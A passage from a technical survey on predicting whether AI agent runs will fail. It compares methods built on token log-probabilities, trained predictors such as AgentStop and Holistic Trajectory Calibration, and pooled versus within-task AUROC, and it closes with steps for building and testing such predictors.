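The drop in entropy is not universal. *Learning Where to Look* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images by zooming in on parts of them. The coordinates in their zoom commands had an average entropy of 0.522, compared with 0.229 for reasoning and 0.006 for answers. Choosing the wrong region was the main cause of about 74% of one model's errors. How entropy relates to errors also depends on the program that runs the agent. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), many of a model's wrong attempts in OpenCode were long and had low entropy, but when the same model ran in ZeroClaw, its wrong attempts had higher entropy than its correct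 ones.

Like Zhao and colleagues, Grotov and Malykh used teacher forcing to score the agent's text with a second model instead of using the agent's own probabilities. Their second model was a small "draft" model, Qwen3-4B. For each token, the method records the negative logprob, the entropy and the gap between the logprob of the written token and that of the draft model's first choice. It summarises each of these with eight statistics, such as the mean, minimum and maximum, separately for reasoning and actions over the last three steps. The lengths of the two parts bring the total to 50 features, which a simple linear model uses to predict whether the next command will run without an error.

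The table shows how well different methods predicted command errors on SWE-Bench Verified.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Agent's stated confidence | 0.57 |
| Mean of the agent's own logprobs over the whole run | 0.65 |
| Draft model without extra training | 0.61 |
| Draft model trained on agent runs, reasoning and actions combined | 0.71 |
| The same, with reasoning and actions separate | 0.76 |
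| Holistic Trajectory Calibration, using the agent's own logprobs | 0.82 |

Separating reasoning from actions raised AUROC by 0.05, but each figure comes from a single experiment and has no confidence interval. The best result still came from a trained predictor that used many features of the agent's own logprobs.

Grotov and Malykh then used the prediction to block commands that seemed likely to fail and have the agent plan again. On SWE-Bench Verified, the share of commands that produced errors fell from 21% to 15%, and token use fell by 14%, but the share of tasks solved also fell, from 49% to 44%. On DA-Code, a set of data science tasks, the error rate fell from 14% to 6% and token use by 19%, while the success rate went from 64% to 63%. The method blocked about 15% of the commands that would have worked, and planning again did not always lead to a solution. A command can also run without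 an error and still be the wrong one, so predicting errors is different from predicting whether a run will succeed.

### Combining the steps of a run

A simple method can reduce a run's step scores to one number by taking their mean, the lowest score, or the score from the first or last step. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) compared such rules for five models on four sets of tool-use tasks, using only the probabilities of action tokens. With Qwen3.5-9B on telecom support tasks, the total probability of each action had an AUROC of 0.73 when averaged over all steps and 0.23 when taken from the first step.

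Across all combinations of score, rule, model and task set, 91 of 240 AUROC values were below 0.5. Many of these came from few runs, but in 21 cases the whole confidence interval was below 0.5, so higher confidence was associated with failure. That could happen if failed actions have lower entropy, as Grotov and Malykh found in coding. No single rule worked for every model and task, so a rule chosen in advance needs testing on labelled runs from the same agent. The same runs can be used to train a predictor that learns how to weight the steps.

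## Training a predictor on the lowest log-probabilities

A developer can use labelled runs to learn how much weight to give each step's probabilities, instead of choosing a rule in advance. Pham and colleagues trained AgentStop this way to predict during a run whether the agent will succeed. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) trained Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC) to estimate, after a run ends, how likely its answer is to be right. AgentStop relies mainly on the lowest token probabilities in each step, while HTC uses 48 statistics computed from the run's whole log-probability record.

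### AgentStop's tasks and agents

Pham and colleagues tested AgentStop on two sets of questions and one set of coding tasks. FRAMES has 824 questions that require multiple documents, and SimpleQA has 4,326 that a single document can answer. The agent could search the web for both. Pham and colleagues first removed every question that the model could answer without internet access. A run that only confirms a remembered answer is probably short and confident, so keeping these questions could have made failures look easier to predict. Of the 668 valid runs on FRAMES, 62% succeeded, as did 86% of the 3,525 on SimpleQA. The coding model had memorised none of the answers to SWE-Bench Verified, so all 500 tasks stayed in, and the agent solved 94 of them.

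The question-answering agent used Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the coding agent used Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B. Both models have 30 billion parameters but use only some of them for each token, so they need about as much energy as a 3-billion-parameter model. Both ran with 4-bit weights. They also ran without a long reasoning phase, so the logprobs come from a short written thought and a piece of code in each step. The sampling settings, including top-p and min-p limits, were those the models' developers recommend.

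An agent had at most 10 steps to answer a question and 100 to complete a coding task. If it reached the limit, it had to give its answer in one extra step. No coding run that went past step 60 succeeded, so Pham and colleagues left out everything after that step.

### From features to a prediction

AgentStop takes the ten smallest logprobs in each step and converts them back to probabilities. It also uses the number of tokens in the step and, to detect agents repeating themselves in a loop, the step's overlap with the previous one. The overlap is the length of the longest sequence of tokens that the two steps share, divided by the number of tokens in the earlier step. If a step has 50 tokens and the next one repeats 40 of them in order, the overlap is 0.8. Pham and colleagues tried other features and dropped those that did not clearly improve AUROC.

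The predictor keeps the features of all earlier steps, so it has $12t - 1$ features after step $t$, or 59 after step 5 and 119 after step 10. That is a lot for the coding data, which contain only 94 successes.

AgentStop combines the features with gradient-boosted decision trees, using a program called XGBoost. A decision tree sorts runs with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the smallest probability in step 3 is below 0.04, and gives each resulting group a score. Training adds one tree at a time, and each new tree fits the errors that the earlier ones leave. The total score then gives the chance of success:

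$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\Big(b + \eta \sum_{m=1}^{M} f_m(x)\Big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the list of features, $f_m(x)$ is the score from tree $m$, and $b$ is a starting value. The learning rate $\eta$ limits each tree's influence, and $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1.

A tree can split on several features, so it can use the token count to correct for the length problem from the previous section. Converting logprobs to probabilities makes almost no difference to a tree, because the values stay in the same order. It would matter for a linear model, which depends on the distances between values.

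Pham and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each agent, task set and step. Only runs that reach step 5 can provide training data for the step 5 classifier. The 30-billion-parameter agent usually took two steps on a SimpleQA question and three or four on a FRAMES question, so the classifiers for later steps had fewer runs to train on.

AgentStop tests its classifiers with nested five-fold cross-validation. The outer loop splits the runs into five groups with the same share of failures, then trains on four groups and tests on the fifth, until each group has been the test set once. The inner loop splits the training runs again to choose settings such as tree depth (3 to 7 levels) and learning rate (0.005 to 0.2). Without the inner loop, a developer might pick settings that happen to suit the test runs, which would inflate the AUROC. Selecting features on the test runs could introduce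 the same bias, although AgentStop uses only two kinds of feature besides the probabilities.

### How well AgentStop predicts failure

The ten smallest probabilities tended to be lower in failed runs than in successful ones. On both question sets, the difference was clearest in steps 2 to 5. On the coding tasks, it was clearer in the first ten steps than in later ones.

The two groups still overlapped a good deal. AgentStop's AUROC was between 0.6 and 0.7 in the first four or five steps of question-answering runs and the first ten steps of coding runs. That was enough to cut wasted energy by 15% to 20% while stopping few runs that would have succeeded. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, however, the predictions were no better than guessing.

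Pham and colleagues measured how much each feature mattered using SHAP values, which divide each prediction into contributions from the individual features. The two or three smallest probabilities in each step generally ranked highest, then the token count or the overlap, and then the other probabilities. The ranking among the ten probabilities is only a rough guide. They are sorted values from the same step and tend to rise and fall together, so the trees can often use one in place of another.

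Pham and colleagues also varied the number of probabilities per step from 1 to 20. For the 30-billion-parameter model on FRAMES, the highest and lowest AUROC differed by at most 0.05, so even one probability per step, together with the token count and the overlap, came within 0.05 of the best setting. They considered this difference small and chose ten for simplicity. But guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, so for a predictor with an AUROC of 0.65, a difference of 0.05 would be a third of its advantage over guessing.

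A classifier trained on one question set also worked on the other. After training on FRAMES, AgentStop had an AUROC of 0.66 on SimpleQA at steps 2 to 4, about the same as after training on SimpleQA itself. After training on SimpleQA, its AUROC on FRAMES was 0.64 at steps 2 to 5. Training on FRAMES itself gave the same result at steps 2 and 3 but reached 0.7 at steps 4 and 5. Both sets contain factual questions, and the same agent answers them with the same search tool, so this is an easy test of transfer. Classifiers did not transfer between the 30-billion- and 1.7-billion-parameter models.

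AgentStop had a less clear advantage over two simpler rules. One stops a run when the smallest logprob in its latest step is too low, and the other uses the mean logprob. Pham and colleagues compared the methods by the energy they saved and the successful runs they stopped, not by AUROC. On the coding tasks, AgentStop was noticeably better at every step tested except the first two. On SimpleQA, both simple rules were fairly competitive from step 3 onward, though AgentStop still beat them at steps 3 and 4. These results don't show how much the extra low probabilities contribute, because AgentStop also uses the token count, the overlap and all the earlier steps.

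### HTC's 48 features

HTC predicted command errors best in Grotov and Malykh's comparison, although Zhang and colleagues designed it to judge finished runs. They argue that one can't detect an earlier mistake from the model's confidence in its last step. Suppose a task has five parts, each with a 90% chance of going right, and any mistake ruins the result. The run then succeeds only 59% of the time, even if the model's 90% confidence in the last part is accurate. This calculation assumes that the parts are independent and that the agent never recovers from a mistake, so it overstates the problem for agents that can correct themselves.

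HTC computes several statistics of the tokens' confidence values in each step. The table shows the main ones for the 60-token steps from the previous section and for a longer step, using each token's probability as its confidence.

| Statistic | 60 tokens at 0.98 | 59 tokens at 0.98, one at 0.05 | 600 tokens at 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Concentration (highest value divided by the mean) | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
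| Spread (standard deviation divided by the mean) | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Skewness (negative if a few values are far below the rest) | 0 | −7.6 | 0 |
| Largest drop from one token to the next | 0 | −0.93 | 0 |
| Entropy across the step's tokens | 4.09 | 4.08 | 6.40 |

HTC can pick up some of the same evidence as AgentStop, even though its 48 features don't include the smallest probability. A single unlikely token has a large effect on two quantities that the features do include, the skewness and the largest drop.

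The entropy in the last row is different from token entropy, which describes the candidates for one position. HTC divides each token's confidence $r_i$ by the step's total and computes the entropy of the resulting shares:

$$E = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i \ln \pi_i, \qquad \pi_i = \frac{r_i}{\sum_j r_j}$$

If all the tokens have similar confidence, $E$ is close to $\ln n$, so it mostly measures step length. In the table, one very unlikely token changes it by 0.01, while a tenfold increase in length changes it by 2.3. The average of this entropy over all steps ranked among HTC's five most important features more often than any other feature. Length therefore probably contributes more to HTC's predictions than the feature's name suggests.

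HTC combines these statistics across the run into four groups of features. Nineteen describe how confidence changes between steps or between tokens. Fourteen describe the first and last steps, and ten give averages and variation over all the steps. The remaining five describe length, such as the number of steps and the average number of tokens per step. Four of the features duplicate others under a different name. For example, "volatility" and "spread" have the same formula.

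A logistic model turns the features into a probability of success:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \ldots + w_{48} x_{48} + b)$$

Training fits the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. One version of HTC keeps all 48 features and penalises large weights. A reduced version uses a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero, which left about 14 features on SimpleQA and 8 on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very difficult questions from many fields.

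Zhang and colleagues chose a linear model because labelled runs are expensive and a more flexible model can fit the noise in a small data set. On SimpleQA, with 100 to 400 runs, HTC had lower average error and varied much less than five alternatives, including XGBoost on the same 48 features and two neural networks that read the confidence values directly. AgentStop uses different features and larger question sets, so trees may still be a good choice for it.

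### How well HTC judges finished runs

Zhang and colleagues tested HTC on eight benchmarks that cover factual questions, mathematics, science and general assistant tasks. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled each final answer as right or wrong. Its labels matched those of human experts on 90% to 95% of a sample, so some of them are probably wrong. The table compares the reduced version of HTC with simpler scores on three of the benchmarks. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, used here without their multiple-choice options.

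| Method | SimpleQA AUROC | GPQA AUROC | HLE AUROC | SimpleQA calibration error | GPQA calibration error | HLE calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's stated confidence | 0.655 | 0.593 | 0.614 | 0.121 | 0.454 | 0.656 |
| Mean confidence, last step | 0.699 | 0.614 | 0.604 | 0.101 | 0.424 | 0.686 |
| The same, with temperature scaling | 0.698 | 0.610 | 0.628 | 0.071 | 0.139 | 0.436 |
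| Mean confidence, all steps | 0.692 | 0.649 | 0.551 | 0.110 | 0.414 | 0.685 |
| HTC, reduced | 0.752 | 0.706 | 0.644 | 0.068 | 0.102 | 0.031 |

HTC had a higher AUROC than the mean confidence of the last step, by 0.05 on SimpleQA, 0.09 on GPQA and 0.04 on HLE. The gain on HLE is the least certain, because HTC's AUROC there had a standard deviation of 0.02 across repeated experiments and the version with all 48 features reached only 0.617.

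The improvement in calibration looks much larger, but part of it comes just from fitting a model to labelled runs. Temperature scaling, the simplest way to do that, adjusts all the confidence scores with one number, and on SimpleQA it calibrated them nearly as well as HTC. In its usual form it can move a score toward 50% but not past it, so it can't correct a model that is 90% confident and usually wrong. HTC can learn a low average success rate through its constant $b$. Its Brier score on HLE was 0.090, which a predictor would also get by giving every run a 10% chance of success if a tenth of the runs succeeded. The reported scores are consistent with a success rate of about 10%, so much of the calibration gain on HLE may come from learning the average.

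Mammen and colleagues compared HTC with a baseline that also learned from labelled runs, a one-variable logistic model that calibrated the mean token probability. They tested both with three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on command-line, database and Python tasks. HTC had the higher AUROC in all nine combinations of model and task (0.575 to 0.800, against 0.454 to 0.702 for the baseline), but its calibration error was worse in five of them. For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on Python tasks, the baseline had a calibration error of only 0.002 but an AUROC of 0.520, so it had learned little beyond the average success rate. Using the whole record improved ranking more consistently than calibration in these tests.

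Many of the 48 features overlap. Zhang and colleagues combined 3,446 runs from seven benchmarks and trained HTC on different groups of features. All 48 gave an AUROC of 0.843, the ten averages and measures of variation alone gave 0.828, and the five length features alone gave 0.783. These values are higher than HTC's results on almost every individual benchmark, probably because some benchmarks are much harder than others and run length helps identify them. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues found in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) that AUROC pooled over many tasks can reflect task difficulty instead of the state of a run.

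### Using HTC on new tasks

An HTC model trained on SimpleQA transferred well to HotpotQA, which also requires finding facts, but poorly to GPQA. On HotpotQA, its AUROC was 0.732, compared with 0.729 for a model trained on HotpotQA itself. On GPQA, its AUROC was 0.629 and its calibration error was 0.304, compared with 0.706 and 0.102 for a model trained on GPQA. The mean confidence of the last step, which requires no training, had an AUROC of 0.614 on GPQA, so the transferred model kept little of HTC's advantage in ranking.

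A predictor applied to a new task can also lose its calibration even if it still ranks runs equally well. Zhang and colleagues trained HTC on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, and applied it to HLE. Its AUROC was 0.645, as good as when it was trained on HLE directly, but its calibration error rose from 0.031 to 0.504. HTC had learned its probabilities from questions that the agent got right much more often. If only the ranking transfers, a developer can still use it to choose which answers to check first, but needs labelled runs from the new task to get usable probabilities.

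Training on several kinds of task slightly improved calibration. Zhang and colleagues trained one model on seven benchmarks and tested it on the 165 validation tasks of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that often requires planning and several tools. Its calibration error was 0.118, compared with 0.142 for a model trained on GAIA. The GAIA-trained model still ranked the runs better, with an AUROC of 0.686 against 0.647, even though it was trained on few runs.

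The version of HTC that Zhang and colleagues tested can't be used to stop a run early, because it needs statistics from the last step and the whole run. They suggest training a version on unfinished runs. Until someone does that, HTC is suited to deciding whether to trust, check or repeat a finished answer, and AgentStop is suited to deciding whether to continue a run.

### Building a predictor

The number of labelled runs needed depends on how precise the test has to be. The three studies used a few hundred to a few thousand for each agent and set of tasks.

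| Study | Tasks | Labelled runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pham and colleagues, 30-billion-parameter models | FRAMES | 668 |
| | SimpleQA | 3,525 |
| | SWE-Bench Verified | 500 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Six benchmarks | 500 each |
| | GPQA | 448 |
| | GAIA (validation set) | 165 |
| Mammen and colleagues, per model | Command line | about 200 |
| | Databases | 1,014 |
| | Python | 971 |

The number of failures or successes, whichever is smaller, often limits how precisely AUROC can be estimated. If the true AUROC is 0.65, a standard approximation gives a 95% margin of error of about 0.11 with 50 failures and 50 successes, and 0.05 with 250 of each. For the coding agent's 406 failures and 94 successes, the margin is 0.06. About 500 runs are therefore enough to distinguish such a predictor from guessing, but often not enough to choose between two similar predictors.

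Collecting runs takes far longer than training. Pham and colleagues estimate that repeating their 500 coding tasks on one laptop would take about five days, while Zhang and colleagues' model trains in under a second. Developers who want to practise first can use the recorded runs that Pham and colleagues published with AgentStop's code. The conference's reviewers gave the work a badge for reproduced results.

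A developer could then proceed as follows:

1. Collect runs with the same model, weight format, sampling settings, prompts and tools that the agent will use in practice. Remove broken tasks, such as the 19 database tasks with faulty reference answers that Mammen and colleagues excluded. For questions, also remove those that the model can answer from memory, unless users are likely to ask them.
2. Label each run as a success or a failure, with automatic tests if possible. If another model grades the answers, check a sample by hand.
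3. Decide when to make the prediction. To stop runs early, use only features from the steps completed by then, and train on runs that reached that point. To judge finished answers, use the whole record.
4. Start with a few features per step: the three to ten smallest logprobs, the mean logprob, the token count and the overlap with the previous step. For a linear model, keep the logprobs as logarithms and also try them as probabilities.
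5. Divide the runs into five groups before choosing features or settings. If there are several runs of the same task, keep them in one group, so that the predictor can't do well by recognising a task from its training data.
6. Train a logistic model and a boosted-tree model. Select features, rescale them and choose settings using only the training groups. Mammen and colleagues chose settings by Brier score.
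7. Test simpler predictors on the same groups: the smallest logprob in the latest step, the mean logprob, and the token count alone. If the trained model doesn't beat them by more than the margin of error, use the simplest one.
8. If the decision requires a probability, fit a one-variable logistic model that converts scores into probabilities, again using only training runs. As long as its slope is positive, it leaves the ranking unchanged.
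9. Collect new labelled runs and repeat the test whenever the model, its weight format, the sampling settings or the type of task changes.

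## Does the predictor detect a failing run or a hard task?

A predictor can give failed runs higher risk scores than successful ones because it detects runs that are going wrong, or because it detects hard tasks. If it detects only difficulty, it gives every run on a hard task a high score, even the runs that succeed. Low logprobs could come from either cause. A vague question may lower them in every run, successful or not, because the model spreads its probability over many possible searches. A mistake would lower them only in the run where it happens.

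Within-task AUROC can show whether the predictor detects failing runs or just hard tasks, because it compares failed runs only with successful runs of the same task by the same model, so difficulty is constant within each pair. Pooled AUROC compares runs of many different tasks, so a high score could reflect either explanation.

### An example with two tasks

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate the difference with two coding tasks from Django, a web framework. An agent attempted each task ten times, solving the easy one nine times and the hard one once. Suppose a predictor ignores what happened in the runs and uses each task's failure rate as the risk score. Every attempt at the easy task then scores 0.1, and every attempt at the hard one scores 0.9. Pairing each of the ten failures with each of the ten successes gives 100 pairs.

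| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | Easy task | 81 | Right order |
| Hard task | Hard task | 9 | Tie |
| Easy task | Easy task | 9 | Tie |
| Easy task | Hard task | 1 | Wrong order |

Ties count as half, so the pooled AUROC is 0.90. Within each task every pair is a tie, so the within-task AUROC is 0.50. This predictor would be good at choosing which task to avoid but wouldn't help choose which of ten attempts at the same task to stop.

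Pooled AUROC is a weighted average of two parts:

$$A_{\text{pool}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1 - w)\,A_{\text{cross}}$$

$A_{\text{within}}$ is the AUROC over pairs from the same task and model, and $A_{\text{cross}}$ is the AUROC over all other pairs. The weight $w$ is the share of pairs that come from the same task and model:

$$w = \frac{\sum_u P_u N_u}{\left(\sum_u P_u\right)\left(\sum_u N_u\right)}$$

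Here $u$ stands for one model on one task, with $P_u$ failures and $N_u$ successes. In the Django example, $w$ is 0.18 and $A_{\text{cross}}$ is 0.988.

The weight $w$ shrinks as the number of tasks grows. If $T$ tasks all have the same number of attempts and the same success rate, $w$ is $1/T$, however many attempts there are. Tasks that the agent always solves or always fails lower it further, because they contribute no within-task pairs. In one set of 500 tasks that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, $w$ was 0.00068. If $A_{\text{within}}$ rose from 0.5 to 1.0 there and $A_{\text{cross}}$ stayed the same, pooled AUROC would rise by only 0.0003.

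A high pooled AUROC doesn't prove that a predictor detects only task difficulty, because a predictor that detected failing runs would also rank most pairs of runs from different tasks correctly.

### Agents that attempted the same tasks repeatedly

To measure the two parts separately, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used public recordings of agents that had attempted the same tasks several times. Within-task AUROC is defined only for model-task combinations with at least one success and one failure, and the last column of the table gives their share.

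| Recordings | Models | Tasks | Runs | Mixed outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (coding) | Three Llama 3 models, 8 to 405 billion parameters | 3,591 | 80,036 | 22% |
| SWE-rebench (coding) | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 6,306 | 67,074 | 28% |
| LiveClawBench (ten domains) | 17 models | 134 | 6,834 | 22% |
| Latent Programming Horizons (coding) | Laguna-XS.2 | 500 | 5,000 | 41% |
| Latent Programming Horizons (coding) | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 5,000 | 35% |

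More than 99.93% of the pairs of runs used to compute pooled AUROC compared different tasks or different models. Differences between tasks mattered more than differences between models. On LiveClawBench, a task's difficulty level and domain predicted failure with a pooled AUROC of 0.826, compared with 0.568 for the model's name.

The main predictors used an agent's behaviour, such as the number and length of its messages, its errors, its repetitions and the words in the transcript. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared them with a "difficulty oracle", which scores a run by how often the same model fails the same task, though nobody has those outcomes for a new task. They also tested two existing systems, Automata, which reduces a run to a sequence of standard activities, and EarlyEval, which predicts failure early in a run.

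| Predictor | Recordings | Part of the run used | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty oracle | SWE-agent | None | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| Issue text and repository | SWE-agent | None | 0.598 | 0.500 |
| Behaviour | SWE-agent | First five turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| Automata | SWE-agent | First turn | 0.565 | 0.507 |
| Behaviour | SWE-rebench | First 2 to 20 turns | 0.660–0.672 | 0.494–0.501 |
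| EarlyEval | SWE-rebench | None | Up to 0.72 | 0.500 |

EarlyEval scored 0.72 before the agent had done anything, so that score could only reflect the task. After the agent's first step, EarlyEval's within-task AUROC was 0.49 to 0.52.

Hidden-state probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, did no better. Over the first ten turns, their within-task AUROC averaged 0.513 for Laguna-XS.2 and 0.509 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The activations contained plenty of information about the task, since a probe could identify the code repository almost perfectly. For Laguna-XS.2, a baseline using only transcript length and number of turns had a higher pooled AUROC than the best probe, but its within-task AUROC was about 0.50. Length can therefore predict failure across tasks without helping to distinguish failed from successful attempts at the same task, which is a reason for caution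 about AgentStop's token counts. These results also raise doubts about Ruan and colleagues' probes, which reportedly predict failure from the first round of interaction.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained a model directly on pairs of runs from the same task to test whether the predictors had missed a signal because their training rewarded detecting difficulty. The model's within-task AUROC on the SWE-agent recordings was 0.547 after five turns, hardly better than 0.543.

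The early signal is better described as weak than as absent. The Laguna-XS.2 data rule out a within-task AUROC above about 0.55 for the probes, but not one of 0.53. The signal was stronger later in runs and for weaker models.

In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) found much larger differences between attempts at the same task. They turned each action and tool result into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and trained a separate classifier for each task on about 33 labelled attempts. On complete runs, the best classifiers had a within-task AUROC of 0.77 to 0.95, depending on the model and benchmark. A version for unfinished runs could stop 45% of customer-service runs early and predict their outcomes with 84% accuracy.

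These results are compatible with the weak early signal, because Gill and colleagues had access to labelled attempts at the same task they were predicting. A classifier can learn from those attempts that a particular action usually ruins the task. A developer who trains a predictor on old tasks and applies it to new ones doesn't have this information. Gill and colleagues also didn't use logprobs.

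### When there is only one run per task

*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) offers a partial test for data without repeated attempts. The study used 3,492 runs by seven models on SWE-Bench Verified, with one run per model on each issue. It scored each issue's difficulty as the share of 16 other models that had failed it. Among runs still going at step 20, this score predicted failure with a pooled AUROC of 0.92, while predictors based on the text of the run reached 0.62 to 0.63.

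Shi and Assunção then checked whether information from the run improved predictions already based on task difficulty and the model's overall ability. Adding the score from one of the text predictors changed AUROC by −0.001, with a 90% interval from −0.003 to 0.000. In all 18 versions they tested, the change was too small to matter under a limit they had set in advance.

They also compared runs of the same issue by different models, which differs from within-task AUROC as defined above because the model varies. The text predictors scored 0.60 to 0.61 on these pairs, but the model's average failure rate alone scored 0.72. When the generally weaker model had solved the issue and the stronger one had failed, the text predictors ordered only 42% of pairs correctly. The predictors had apparently learned to recognise the weaker models, even without their names. A logprob predictor trained on several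 models together could do the same, because models differ in how confident their probabilities are.

### What is known about logprobs

Pham and colleagues ran each task only once with each agent, so no same-task pairs exist and $w$ is zero. AgentStop's AUROC of 0.6 to 0.7 therefore can't show that it detects failing runs. Differences between tasks could explain the whole result, though differences between models can't, because each classifier used runs from only one model. AgentStop also transferred successfully between two sets of factual questions, but it could have done so by detecting hard questions rather than failing runs.

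A next step would be to apply Shi and Assunção's method to AgentStop, which would require no new agent runs. AgentStop's coding agent worked on the same 500 issues, and other models' results on those issues are public. One could train a predictor on the difficulty score alone, add AgentStop's features, and check whether AUROC rises. With only 94 successes, this test might miss a small improvement.

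No published study appears to report within-task AUROC for token logprobs on agent runs. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested behaviour and activations instead. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected the data needed to test logprobs in *Last Step Matters*. They ran five models eight times on each of several hundred research questions and recorded token probabilities at every step. The smallest logprob in a finished run had an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.76, depending on the model and benchmark, but they calculated it over all tasks together. They repeated one analysis separately for easy, medium and hard tasks, using only the agent's stated confidence.

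Indirect evidence suggests that token probabilities can separate correct from incorrect finished attempts at the same task. *Klear-AgentForge* (2025) tested ways of choosing the best of several attempts, where knowing the task's difficulty doesn't help because every attempt shares the same task. Choosing by token confidence, which measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are on its most likely tokens, gave the most consistent improvement. With eight attempts per task, the chosen run was correct on 45.2% of SWE-Bench Verified tasks. These results are success rates, not AUROC, and the choice came after all the attempts had finished.

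### Reasoning problems

Researchers have tested token probabilities within tasks more directly on reasoning problems, where repeated answers are easy to collect. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had five models answer competition maths and graduate science questions many times each. They measured the model's certainty at each token in four ways and averaged each measure over the whole answer.

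For every model and measure, certainty was better at identifying questions the model usually got right than at separating right from wrong answers to the same question. With GPT-OSS-20B, the within-question AUROC was close to 0.5 for all four measures. With three of the other four models, it was also close to 0.5 or below for the entropy and the logprob of the most likely token. With the small Gemma 4 E4B, the measures did comparatively well at both.

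This is the closest published test of AgentStop's signal, but unlike AgentStop, Zhou and colleagues averaged over all tokens, which can hide the few unlikely ones, and their models answered without tools. An agent can receive a misleading search result in one attempt and a useful one in the next, so its attempts may differ in ways that repeated answers to a maths problem don't.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) shows that a predictor can score well across problems yet do no better than chance at separating right from wrong answers to the same problem. Earlier work had trained a probe on a model's activations to predict, after four tokens, whether the model's answer to a maths problem would be right. Bulut reconstructed this experiment with 128 problems and 256 answers to each from a 7-billion-parameter model. The probe's pooled AUROC was 0.849, close to the published 0.84. On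 the 22 problems with enough right and wrong answers to compare within each problem, its AUROC was 0.496 (95% interval 0.466 to 0.527). The within-problem AUROC stayed near 0.5 at all ten positions tested, up to 512 tokens.

Bulut trained a probe after subtracting each problem's average activations. It was also at chance after four tokens but reached 0.556 after 32, so the activations contained some information about the attempt, though little on average. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) also reports that AUROC falls sharply in comparisons between attempts at the same question.

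Bulut separately tested early features that included entropy and surprisal (the negative logprob). The baseline used the problem's official difficulty level, its topic, simple text statistics and the model's name. Adding 15 features from the first 512 tokens of each answer, some of them based on activations, raised AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85. The test set had only 17 problems, and the 95% interval for the change ran from −0.05 to +0.17. The experiment found no clear benefit from the early features, but it was too small to rule out a useful one.

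### Training an agent to state its confidence

Verbal confidence, the score an agent gives when asked, has the same problem. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to state at each step how likely it was to complete the task. The training reward included 1 minus the Brier score, the squared error of the stated probability, so the average reward was highest when the model stated its true chance of success.

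On recorded runs in three simulated environments, pooled AUROC was 0.46 to 0.58 before training and 0.68 to 0.85 after. Hathidara calculated these figures over individual steps, so they can reflect a step's position in the run as well as the task's difficulty. If failed runs last longer, a late step is more likely to belong to a failed run. A predictor that used only the step number and output length reached 0.79 to 0.86. AgentStop avoids the position problem by training a separate classifier for each step.

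Hathidara then trained agents on their own live runs, with six attempts per task, and measured AUROC both within and between tasks. Most of the improvement came from recognising hard tasks. The trained agent's confidence at its first step indicated which tasks it would fail, but separating successful from failed attempts at the same task remained difficult. One environment, a set of text adventure games, showed some early within-task signal.

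Before training, low average token entropy in the recorded runs predicted success better than stated confidence did in all three environments. After training, its AUROC fell to 0.40 in the text games and 0.43 in an online shopping environment, so lower entropy predicted failure in both. These figures are all pooled across tasks because there was only one recorded run per task.

### Knowing which tasks are hard is still useful

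Detecting difficulty may be enough for AgentStop's purpose. If a user tries each task once, stopping a run that would fail saves the same energy whether the classifier has detected a mistake or a hard task. Pham and colleagues' estimated savings of 15% to 20% therefore hold under either explanation, as long as the user's tasks resemble those in the test. There may also be many tasks on which no attempt would succeed, so stopping those runs would not lose any successes. In Shi and Assunção's data, 45% of all failures were on issues that none of the seven models solved.

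If the predictor detects only task difficulty, though, a developer could estimate difficulty before the agent starts and save the energy of the first steps too. Results vary widely. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues reached a pooled AUROC of about 0.6 using the text of an issue and its repository. They also cite a model that uses more information about each task and reached 0.841 on SWE-Bench Verified. AgentStop's 0.6 to 0.7 comes from a different agent, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they show that a predictor based on the run needs to be compared with one based on the task.

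Token probabilities could also help divide compute between tasks. Zhou and colleagues used the model's certainty at the start of an answer to decide how many answers to generate for each question, and its certainty near the end to weight the answers in a vote. Compared with always generating 256 answers and taking the most common one, this cut token use by 82% and raised accuracy from 78.7% to 79.5%. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also found, in simulations with a fixed token budget, that choosing tasks well led to more completed tasks than stopping runs early did.

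When the alternative to continuing a run is restarting the same task, the predictor must distinguish failing runs from successful runs of that task. Restarting can help when a run is failing on a task the agent usually solves. If the agent almost always fails the task, the next attempt will probably fail too, and a predictor that detects only difficulty would trigger most of its restarts on such tasks.

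### How to test a logprob predictor

1. **Run each task about ten times.** Use the agent's normal sampling settings, because greedy decoding may produce nearly identical runs.
2. **Split the data by task.** AgentStop's ordinary split was safe only because each task appeared once.
3. **Predict after a fixed number of steps.** A prediction "a quarter of the way through" depends on the final length of the run, which nobody knows while the agent is working and which may itself predict failure.
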